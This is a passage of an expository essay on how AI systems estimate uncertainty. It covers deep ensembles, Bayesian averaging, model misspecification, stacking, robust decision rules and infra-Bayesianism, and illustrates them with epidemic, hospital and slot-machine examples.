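If ensembles work because they approximate Bayesian averaging, a better approximation should work better. Izmailov and colleagues computed a near-exact average, which was more accurate than an ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test pictures but less accurate than a single network on heavily distorted ones. On the most strongly pixelated pictures, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

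*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, many pixels near the edge are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A network multiplies each pixel by a weight, so the weight for such a pixel never affects a prediction during training. Its posterior is therefore the same as its prior, just as the health officials' odds stayed at four to one.

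So a network drawn from the posterior has random weights for the edge pixels. Suppose noise raises 400 of these pixels to a brightness of 0.5, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1. Together, the pixels add a random amount to the signal inside the network, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √400 = 1, which could easily outweigh the digit's contribution.

Averaging over many networks does not remove this error. In a linear model, additions of +1 and −1 would average to zero. But many networks replace negative signals with zero, so the −1 becomes 0 and the average is +0.5.

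Ordinary training avoids the problem because its penalty on large weights pushes unused weights to zero. A single network and every member of a deep ensemble therefore ignore the edge pixels. They also ignore any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training data, such as the difference between two pixels that are always equally bright. McCormick argues that data with many variables usually occupy a thin part of the space of possible inputs, so such combinations should be common.

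Izmailov and colleagues repaired the average with a prior that allows little variation in directions where the training inputs hardly varied. The repaired average was competitive with deep ensembles, but it still did worse than a single network when they changed the contrast of the pictures. They could test only small networks because the method takes so much computation.

These results count against a particular prior more than against averaging. The data did not determine the weights for the edge pixels, and the mistake was to assume in advance that those pixels probably mattered. The members of a deep ensemble share the opposite assumption, that the pixels probably don't matter, which is right when the edge contains only noise. If a lit pixel at the edge were a warning light, every member would ignore it, so the ensemble would show no disagreement.

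The near-exact average was also slightly better than a deep ensemble at noticing unfamiliar pictures. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether its confidence was lower on photographs of house numbers than on the kinds of objects it had learned. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.88 and the ensemble scored 0.85. An agent that can stop and ask for help may gain more from noticing unfamiliar inputs than it loses through worse answers on distorted ones.

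### Whether one larger network would do

A deep ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation as one, and that computation could instead go to a larger single network. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four small image networks with one larger network. Both had a Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities, where lower is better) of about 0.084 on familiar pictures and 0.210 on newly collected ones. They also improved on a single small network for mostly the same pictures, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on familiar pictures and 0.76 on new ones.

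A simple identity helps explain this. If disagreement is the variance of the members' predictions, added up over the possible outcomes, then

average Brier score of the members − Brier score of the ensemble = disagreement

If cases rise, the two networks that gave a 90% and a 10% chance of this score 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82. The averaged forecast of 50% scores 0.50, which is 0.32 lower. This difference equals the variance of the two forecasts (0.16 for each of the two outcomes). Disagreement therefore measures how much averaging improves on the members' average score, and a larger network may make the same gain in another way.

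Abe and colleagues also tested whether disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs. Their ensembles did disagree more on new pictures, but the individual networks were also less certain about those pictures, and this accounted for nearly all the difference. At the same level of individual uncertainty, the networks disagreed about as much on familiar pictures as on new ones. Exact Bayesian inference, which is possible for simpler models, did produce extra disagreement on new inputs. The researchers concluded that ensemble members should not be treated as true samples from the posterior.

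Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that doubling the number of filters in a network did not improve its performance under medium or strong distortion. The two findings are compatible, because Abe and colleagues chose larger networks that were as accurate as the ensemble on familiar data, and they acknowledge that such a network can be hard to train. Even with a well-matched single network, an agent can't tell from a prediction of 50% whether the outcome is like a coin toss or whether two plausible models predict opposite results.

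### Members that are wrong together

Networks can agree because they share a limitation. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that learn from connected points, such as traffic sensors along roads. Separately trained members made very similar predictions, even when the inputs changed and the members' errors grew. On the changed inputs, using an ensemble improved the logarithmic score by less than 3%. These networks smooth information between neighbouring points, which limits how much they can differ. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, similarly warns that an ensemble gives a narrow range when its members' predictions are highly correlated, even if all of them are wrong.

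Epidemiologists faced this problem with CovidSim, the Imperial College simulation that influenced the British lockdown in 2020. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes how Peter Coveney, Wouter Edeling and colleagues ran it thousands of times with different plausible inputs. Of its 940 parameters, 19 dominated the predictions, and three of those accounted for half to two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. In one scenario, the average number of predicted deaths was almost double the figure from the single run Imperial had published, and some rare outcomes were five to six times as high.

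That was a large improvement on a single number. But all the runs used the same code and the same account of how people meet. When the researchers compared the runs with real data, they found substantial bias and concluded in 2021 that varying the parameters was not enough. Climate models also share code and assumptions, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent models would be.

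The choice of random starts can itself determine how much an ensemble disagrees. Suppose a program fits the epidemic model to early growth of 0.2 a day by gradually reducing the error

(b − g − 0.2)²

Each step changes the contact rate b and the recovery rate g by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum never changes. The starting values then determine which of the many well-fitting models the program finds:

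| Starting value of both rates | Fitted b | Fitted g | Predicted growth after halving contacts, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | −0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.125 |

The first row is Model A and the third is Model B. If a developer draws all the starting values from between 0.45 and 0.55, every member will predict that a partial closure makes cases fall, even if the developer trains a hundred members instead of five.

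Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a general version for linear models with more weights than data points. Let α be the standard deviation of the starting weights and τ that of a reasonable prior. Then

variance of the ensemble's predictions ÷ true posterior variance = (α/τ)²

The ensemble matches the posterior only when developers happen to draw the starting weights with the same spread (α) as the prior (τ). If α is 0.1 and τ is 1, the ensemble's variance is a hundredth of what it should be. If α is larger than τ, its members disagree too much.

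Young's other theorem covers networks trained on many simulated problems until they give the best possible forecast. In his example, a hidden fair coin decides whether an event in a new setting has a probability of 10% or 90%, and the training data contain no information about the coin. With enough training, every network gives the best forecast, which is 50%. The real uncertainty about the coin's effect is 0.53 bits, the same as the disagreement between the two networks that gave 10% and 90%. But in Young's simulation, the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end.

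The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated, so calibration tests would not reveal a problem. But an agent that chose experiments by where the ensemble's models disagree would conclude it had nothing to learn, even though a few observations in the new setting would remove nearly all the uncertainty. Young therefore wants researchers to say whether more of the same data would remove an uncertainty, because an ensemble's disagreement does not reliably show this.

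### Looking for disagreement on purpose

Instead of hoping that random starts lead to different models, researchers can search for them. The statistician Leo Breiman described a "Rashomon effect" in 2001, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type that fits nearly as well as the best one:

loss of the model ≤ lowest loss + ε

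Here ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses. The analyst looks for the largest and smallest answers that any model in the set gives to a question. If infections last between 2.5 and 10 days, Models A and B give the two extreme answers for the epidemic, and the search finds both wherever it starts.

In 2020 Charles Marx and colleagues applied this idea to simple models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. On one widely used dataset, they found a model that was 1% less accurate than the best model but disagreed with it about 17% of people. Across all the models within that margin, 44% of people would get a different prediction depending on which model a court used. Two years later, Rui Xin and colleagues listed every near-best decision tree of a limited size. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, because far too many settings fit the data well.

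*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by Yoonho Lee and colleagues, offers a method for networks. Suppose all the cows in a set of training photographs stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. A network can label them by the animal or by the background. The method has two stages:

1. Train one network with several output layers, called heads. All the heads must fit the labelled photographs, but their answers on a second, unlabelled set should be as independent of one another as possible. If the second set includes cows on sand, one head can learn to use the animal and another the background.
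2. Get labels for a few photographs in the second set, and keep the head that predicts them best.

One labelled photograph of a cow on sand would be enough to choose between those two heads. Lee and colleagues report much better results than earlier methods when the training data are highly ambiguous. But the second set has to contain the unusual combinations. If its cows also stand only on grass, the two rules give the same answers on it, and training does not reward separating them.

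An agent with a world model may be able to avoid that limitation by listing the actions it is considering and training models that fit past data but disagree about what those actions would do. The second stage is then harder, because the agent can get labels for an untried action only by trying it.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) criticises standard ensembles because their disagreement comes only from random starting points in training. It instead trains ensemble members under different assumptions about how far future data might depart from the training data, so their disagreement should reflect possible changes in conditions.

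Searching for disagreement can turn up too much of it, which is the opposite of the problem with random starts. A sufficiently flexible network can fit all past data and still predict almost anything about a new action. The developer therefore has to limit the type of model, the margin ε or the changes to consider, and these limits act as a prior. They at least make the assumptions explicit. The spread of the starting weights is also an assumption about the world, but few developers would think of it as one.

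### Uncertainty in the weights of a single large network

Training even five copies of a very large network can cost too much, so several recent methods start from one trained network and vary its weights. The Laplace approximation, an old method of this kind, places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is narrow in stiff directions, where a small change spoils the fit, and wide in sloppy ones. A computer cannot store all the directions for a network with millions of weights, so it keeps only some.

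Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, keep the few directions in which the fit is most sensitive. The variance in each one is

variance = 1/(β × sensitivity + 1/prior variance)

In standard Bayesian inference, β grows in proportion to the number of data points, so with a lot of data these directions have almost no variance left. Edeling and Coveney remove that growth, then add directions until the network's 90% ranges contain at least 90% of some held-out results.

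They tested the method on a network of about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Three directions were enough with their version of β. With the standard version, the 90% ranges contained only about 60% of the results even with 50 directions.

A test on a network that writes the formulas of molecules was less successful. The original network produced 8,692 valid formulas in 10,000 attempts. The number fell to 6,863 when the researchers varied the network's weights in one direction, and to 4,435 when they varied them in three. The standard version of β left the number almost unchanged. Highfield notes that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's false statements.

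The choice of which directions to vary is a more basic concern for an agent. In the example of the drug cleared by the kidneys and the liver, a method that keeps only the sensitive direction would vary the sum of the two rates and fix their difference. Its ranges would then be far too narrow for a patient whose kidneys have failed, and testing them on healthy patients would not reveal this.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, takes the opposite approach. Its method varies the network's parameters freely, but only in directions that leave its predictions on the training data unchanged. In the drug example, it would fix the sum of the two rates and vary their difference. If the network's prediction for a new input changes a lot under this variation, the training data did not determine that prediction.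 The thesis reports the best results so far for large models on calibration and recognising unfamiliar inputs.

This method relies on directions where the weights keep their prior spread, the same feature that made the near-exact average fail on noisy pictures. The thesis derives the method for a linear approximation to the network, in which random changes to the weights cancel out in the average prediction and only widen the range of predictions around it. The width of that range still depends on the prior, so it is more reliable as a sign that the data leave a prediction uncertain than as a measure of how uncertain it is.

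Weights are also only one source of uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning* describes a network that predicted how quickly cloud droplets merge into rain. Variation in the weights contributed less to the uncertainty than any other source the researchers considered, and the training and testing data contributed most. An agent that varied only the weights would have missed most of the uncertainty.

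## What follows if none of the candidate models is true

In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The unexplained part is about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Similar deviations in the orbit of Uranus had been explained by an unseen planet, Neptune, so he proposed another, Vulcan. Others suggested a belt of dust. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall noted that gravity would turn the orbit by the right amount if it weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2.

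An astronomer in 1900 could have given each proposed explanation of Mercury's anomalous orbit a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. But the right explanation, general relativity, was not among them, because Einstein did not complete the theory until 1915. An ensemble of a thousand Newtonian models, each with a different mass or orbit for the hypothetical planet Vulcan, would not have contained it either.

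The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when another, which nobody had yet conceived, fitted the evidence of the time just as well. He concluded that today's theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach replied in 2011 that most scientific work is recent and that the most successful theories have hardly changed in that time, so failures from an age with far fewer scientists are a poor guide to how today's theories will fare. His reply is reassuring about the structure of the atom but much less so about a new disease, for which an AI system may have a week of data and a dozen models that a language model has just proposed.

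The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that the real world is much more complex than any model could capture, yet nearly all reinforcement learning theory assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly right. Other agents make this assumption even harder to satisfy. Suppose two trading programs each try to predict the other from a list of possible strategies. A program that learns to do well against every strategy on its list may have to use a strategy that is not on it. If both programs use the same list, at least one of them then faces an opponent whose strategy is missing from its list. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call this the "grain of truth" problem, which remains open despite some progress.

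### What updating does when every model is wrong

An agent that uses Bayes' rule gets no direct sign that the truth is missing. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed what happens as data accumulate. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(x) is the true probability of an outcome x and M(x) is the model's, then

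divergence of M = the sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x)/M(x)) over all outcomes x

This is the average number of extra bits it takes to record an outcome with a code based on the model instead of the truth.

The closest model need not be the best one to act on. Suppose a hospital has quiet, busy and overflowing days, and two models of how often each occurs:

| | Quiet | Busy | Overflowing | Divergence, in bits per day |
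|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0 |
| Model C | 70% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 0.106 |
| Model D | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.506 |

An overflowing day favours D by 40 to 1, but such days are rare, and each quiet day favours C by 7 to 3. On average, the evidence for C grows by 0.4 bits a day. If 100 days match the true percentages exactly, they favour C by about a trillion to one.

Keeping a reserve ward open loses the hospital 1 a day. Without the ward, it loses 100 on each day it overflows. Model C predicts an average loss of 0.5 a day without the ward, so the hospital closes it, and then loses an average of 5 a day. Model D is a much worse forecaster, but it would have led to the right decision, which was to keep the ward open. The hospital could avoid this mistake by scoring the models on the decisions they recommend, though only after some overflowing days. Over 100 days, it would have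 lost 500 by following C and 100 by following D.

### When more data makes the posterior worse

The posterior may not even converge to the closest model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a simple problem in which it moved away from that model as data arrived. In one version, a fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The candidate models are polynomials of every degree from 0 (a constant) to 50. Each assumes the same amount of noise at every x, which is false because half the points have none.

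The flat line y = 0 is still the best candidate, and the prior gave it substantial weight. But in the experiments, the posterior shifted to ever more complex models as the sample grew, and these predicted new points badly. In related tests with a single large but finite model, standard updating eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have needed with a correct model.

This happens because a mixture of curves can make predictions that are more certain at some values of x than at others, which no single candidate can do. Curves that all pass close to zero at x = 0 give similar predictions there and different ones elsewhere, so their average is more certain at x = 0, which is closer to the true pattern of noise. The mixture therefore gives the data a higher probability than the flat line does, and the curves keep their weight even though they predict y less accurately.

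Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to update more slowly, by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. SafeBayes picks the η for which models drawn from the posterior would have best predicted each data point from the earlier ones. On 100 points from the coin example, it chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was correct, it did only slightly worse than standard updating. The researchers say further study is needed to find out whether standard updating fails in similar ways on real data.

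A lower learning rate would not help the hospital, because slower updating leads to the same model in the end. With η = 0.4, the 100 days of data still favour Model C by about 65,000 to one.

### Weighting models by how well they predict together

Stacking weights each model by what it adds to the others, rather than by the probability that it is the single true model. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, fit each model without one data point, record the probability it gives to that point, and repeat this for every point. They then choose the weights that give the combined forecast the best total logarithmic score.

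For the 100 hospital days, the two methods give:

| | Weight of C | Weight of D | Chance of overflow | Divergence, in bits per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior weights | almost 100% | about one in a trillion | 0.5% | 0.106 |
| Stacking | 85% | 15% | 3.4% | 0.022 |

The stacked forecast implies an average loss of 3.4 a day without the reserve ward, so the hospital keeps the ward open. But stacking is also designed to produce good forecasts, not good decisions. If keeping the ward open caused a loss of 4 a day, the hospital would close it, even though the true average loss without it is 5.

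Yao and colleagues give an example in which the data follow a bell curve with mean 3.4 and the eight candidate models are bell curves with means 1 to 8. With 200 observations that average 3.4, the posterior odds of mean 3 over mean 4 are about 500 million to one, whereas stacking gives roughly 60% of the weight to mean 3 and 40% to mean 4. Listing a model more than once can also change the posterior, but it doesn't change the stacked forecast. With 15 observations that average 3.4, the odds are only 4.5 to one, so listing mean 4 five times with equal priors would make it more probable than mean 3.

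No weighting can recover the truth in this example, because a mixture of two bell curves is wider than one. Stacking is also unstable with little data. Yao and colleagues found that its estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five data points per parameter. Stacking also scores only predictions of data like those already collected, so it cannot distinguish between the two epidemic models, which predict the same early case counts.

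### The harm bound without a true theory

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail bounds the risk of harm by the highest risk under any plausible theory, and the proof assumes that the true theory has nonzero prior probability. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum draft, objects that the bound guarantees nothing if this assumption fails. Developers also can't easily check the assumption, because they would have to show that one of the system's theories describes the world correctly wherever harm is at stake, which is much of what they wanted the guarantee to provide. The draft acknowledges that Bengio and colleagues state the assumption openly.

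The hospital example shows how the bound can fail. Suppose a guardrail starts with equal weight on Models C and D and treats overflow as the harm. Its highest estimate of the risk is D's 20%, which is above the true 5%. After 100 days, D drops out of the plausible set unless the threshold for staying in is below about one in a trillion. The highest estimate is then 0.5%, a tenth of the true risk. The proof guarantees that a true theory will probably keep enough weight to stay in the set, but it doesn't cover a false theory that happens to be cautious enough.

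Bengio and colleagues show that, for independent observations, their convergence result still holds when the true theory is missing, but it then applies to the theories closest to the truth. As Model C shows, the closest theory can understate the risk. They also list as an open problem whether a bound could rely on partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong, so that no theory would need to describe everything correctly.

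The draft's conclusion that misspecification "voids the guarantee entirely" is slightly too strong. The same proof works for a theory that gives the right probabilities for the observations and overstates the harm. This requirement is weaker than complete truth, but it is still demanding because the theory must give exact probabilities for everything an agent observes.

### Adding models after a failure

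The most natural response is to look for new models when the old ones predict badly, as Murphy's Model Discovery Agent does by prompting a language model for more. The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed an "open-minded" form of Bayesian inference that can add new hypotheses during learning. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* shows that their proposal loses the usual guarantee of converging to the true hypothesis, and offers a forward-looking variant that keeps a version of that guarantee.

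Adding hypotheses late is risky because people write them after seeing the data. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, somebody can propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis gives the data about a million times the probability that the fair coin does. It will probably fail within a few more tosses, but somebody can then propose another that fits the longer sequence. Judging each hypothesis only on data that arrive after it is proposed removes this unfair advantage.

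The agent also has to notice that its models are failing. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that can press a left or a right button. In one of its models, the right button pays 75% of the time and the left one 50%, and in the other these rates are reversed. In reality both buttons pay half the time. While the agent presses the right button, the payouts match the second model, so it switches to the left. The payouts there match the first model, so it eventually switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. No single result is impossible under either model, so the agent never looks for a third. Checking the long-run frequencies would reveal the problem, because each model predicts that one button pays 75% of the time and neither does.

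An agent can also allow for surprises before they happen. Halpern and colleagues give each action a a probability s(a) of producing something the agent's models cannot explain, and a value v for discovering it:

value of a = s(a) × v + (1 − s(a)) × value of a according to the known models

Suppose the best familiar action is worth 10. A less familiar one is worth 6 according to the known models, but has a 20% chance of a surprise. If a surprise is worth 30, the unfamiliar action is worth 10.8 and the agent tries it. If a surprise is worth 20, the unfamiliar action is worth only 8.8 and the agent chooses the familiar one. The agent cannot estimate the chance or value of a surprise from its models, because both are guesses about things it has not thought of. It will therefore explore if it expects surprises to be pleasant and stay with what it knows if it expects disasters.

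### Allowing for models near each candidate

Economists have developed a way to prepare for unlisted models without naming them. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed that a decision-maker should treat each candidate as an approximation and guard against models close to it. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give conditions on preferences that lead to rules of this kind. Written in terms of losses, Hansen and Sargent's version is

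robust loss = the largest value, over all models p, of (expected loss under p − λ × divergence of p from the nearest candidate)

The divergence here uses natural logarithms. Distant models count for less because λ penalises them, and a smaller λ means more fear of misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses the phrase "protective belt" for the unlisted models around the candidates. Nobody has to search through them all, because the rule equals

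robust loss = the largest value, over the candidates q, of λ × ln(the average of e^(loss/λ) under q)

Suppose the hospital has only Model C. With λ = 50, the robust loss without the reserve ward is 50 × ln(0.995 + 0.005 × e²), or about 1.6. Because this is more than 1, the hospital keeps the ward open, even though closing it would be the better choice if Model C were true. The nearby model that produces this result has an overflow probability of 3.6%. With λ = 100, the robust loss is about 0.9, and the hospital closes the ward.

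This example illustrates a theorem by Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues. Within their framework, anyone who always prefers an action that does better under every candidate model must be using the plain worst-case rule. Someone who fears that all the candidates are wrong will therefore sometimes prefer an action that does worse under every one of them.

The definition of robust loss also provides a guarantee:

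true expected loss ≤ robust loss + λ × divergence of the truth from the nearest candidate

For the hospital, the right-hand side is 1.6 + 50 × 0.074, or 5.3, and the true loss is 5. The guarantee weakens as the truth gets further from the candidates, and nobody knows how far away it is. The guarantee also disappears for events that every candidate rules out. If Model C gave overflow a probability of zero, the truth's divergence from Model C would be infinite, and the robust loss without the ward would be zero for any λ.

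### Hypotheses that leave something open

A third approach is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. For example, the claim that Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 40 to 46 arcseconds a century was true in 1900 whether the cause was the hypothetical planet Vulcan or relativity. An astronomer could have used it to predict Mercury's position without knowing the cause, but not to predict that the Sun bends starlight.

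Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory called infra-Bayesianism on this idea. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) presents it as an answer to the problem of a prior that leaves out the truth. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, known as a credal set. The agent learns which hypotheses fit and judges each action by the worst distribution that a hypothesis allows. This is more flexible than guarding against the worst of several complete models, because the world may behave according to a different member of the set each time.

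Kosoy and Pathak study this in a game between a learner and an adversary. One partial hypothesis is true, but the learner doesn't know which. In each round:

1. The learner chooses an action.
2. The adversary chooses any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows for that action.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from it and receives the reward.

Let V be the highest average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee. The learner's regret over T rounds is

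regret = T × V − total expected reward

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that a learner can keep regret to about √T over T rounds in a large class of such games, but did not show how to compute the learner's choices quickly. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient method for one case, where actions and outcomes are points in a ball and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average regret per round is then 1/√T, which is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

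The method keeps a region that summarises what it has learned about which outcomes are possible. It scores each action by its worst outcome, whether inside or outside the region, after adding a bonus to each outcome's reward. The bonus is larger for outcomes that fit the region less well, so implausible outcomes count for less. The method repeats the highest-scoring action until the average outcome fits the region too poorly, then enlarges the region and chooses again. The misfit it allows shrinks as it repeats the action. It may never learn the whole true hypothesis, but it misses only the parts that the adversary never uses.

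Small changes make the problem much harder. If the outcomes lie in a simplex (the shape formed by all lists of probabilities) instead of a ball, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This is true even when the true hypothesis is known and the only task is to find the best action. The theory is therefore a long way from an agent that could handle the real world.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the state doesn't change. In one test, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%, and the rates can change at every step. The agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees it at least a 40% chance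 of a payout. It would do so even if the first had paid out more often for a long time, since an adversary might be using those payouts as a lure.

In another test, one machine pays 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better machine also has a chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gives no probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worst. The results for agents that always choose the action they currently rate highest were:

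| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In dangerous worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times as large, because it kept avoiding the better machine. But the test shows little about missing models, because the Bayesian agent's hypotheses already included risky worlds, with a prior probability of 1%. It mainly shows how the agents cope with a poor prior. A fairer test of the theory's main claim would use a danger that neither agent's hypotheses fully described.

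### Failures without a warning

Suppose the disease in the epidemic example spreads mainly through drinking water that patients have contaminated. Early cases could still grow at 0.2 a day, as Models A and B predict. Under both models a full closure stops the epidemic, so a report on the surviving models would list that as a point of agreement. But if people keep drinking the water at home during the closure, cases will keep rising. The officials cannot learn this from the early counts, which fit Model A, Model B and spread through water.

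Waiting for a failure before adding models helps only after the closure has failed. Guarding against nearby models does not help either if A and B assign zero probability to continued growth after a full closure. A weaker hypothesis is more likely to be true but can guarantee less. For example, a partial hypothesis that covers only the early growth and leaves the effect of a closure open would be true, but in its worst case every closure fails, so it gives the officials no reason to prefer one.

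Harm may therefore be the first sign that the true model is missing from the candidates. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a colonial governor in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. His model predicted fewer snakes, but people bred them for the money, many escaped, and the number of cobras rose. Nothing he had seen before the bounty contradicted his model. He could have limited the damage by trying the bounty in one district first, just as the health officials could close one town and see whether its cases fall. But a trial has to last long enough for the missing mechanism to appear, and people might not have started breeding snakes within a month.
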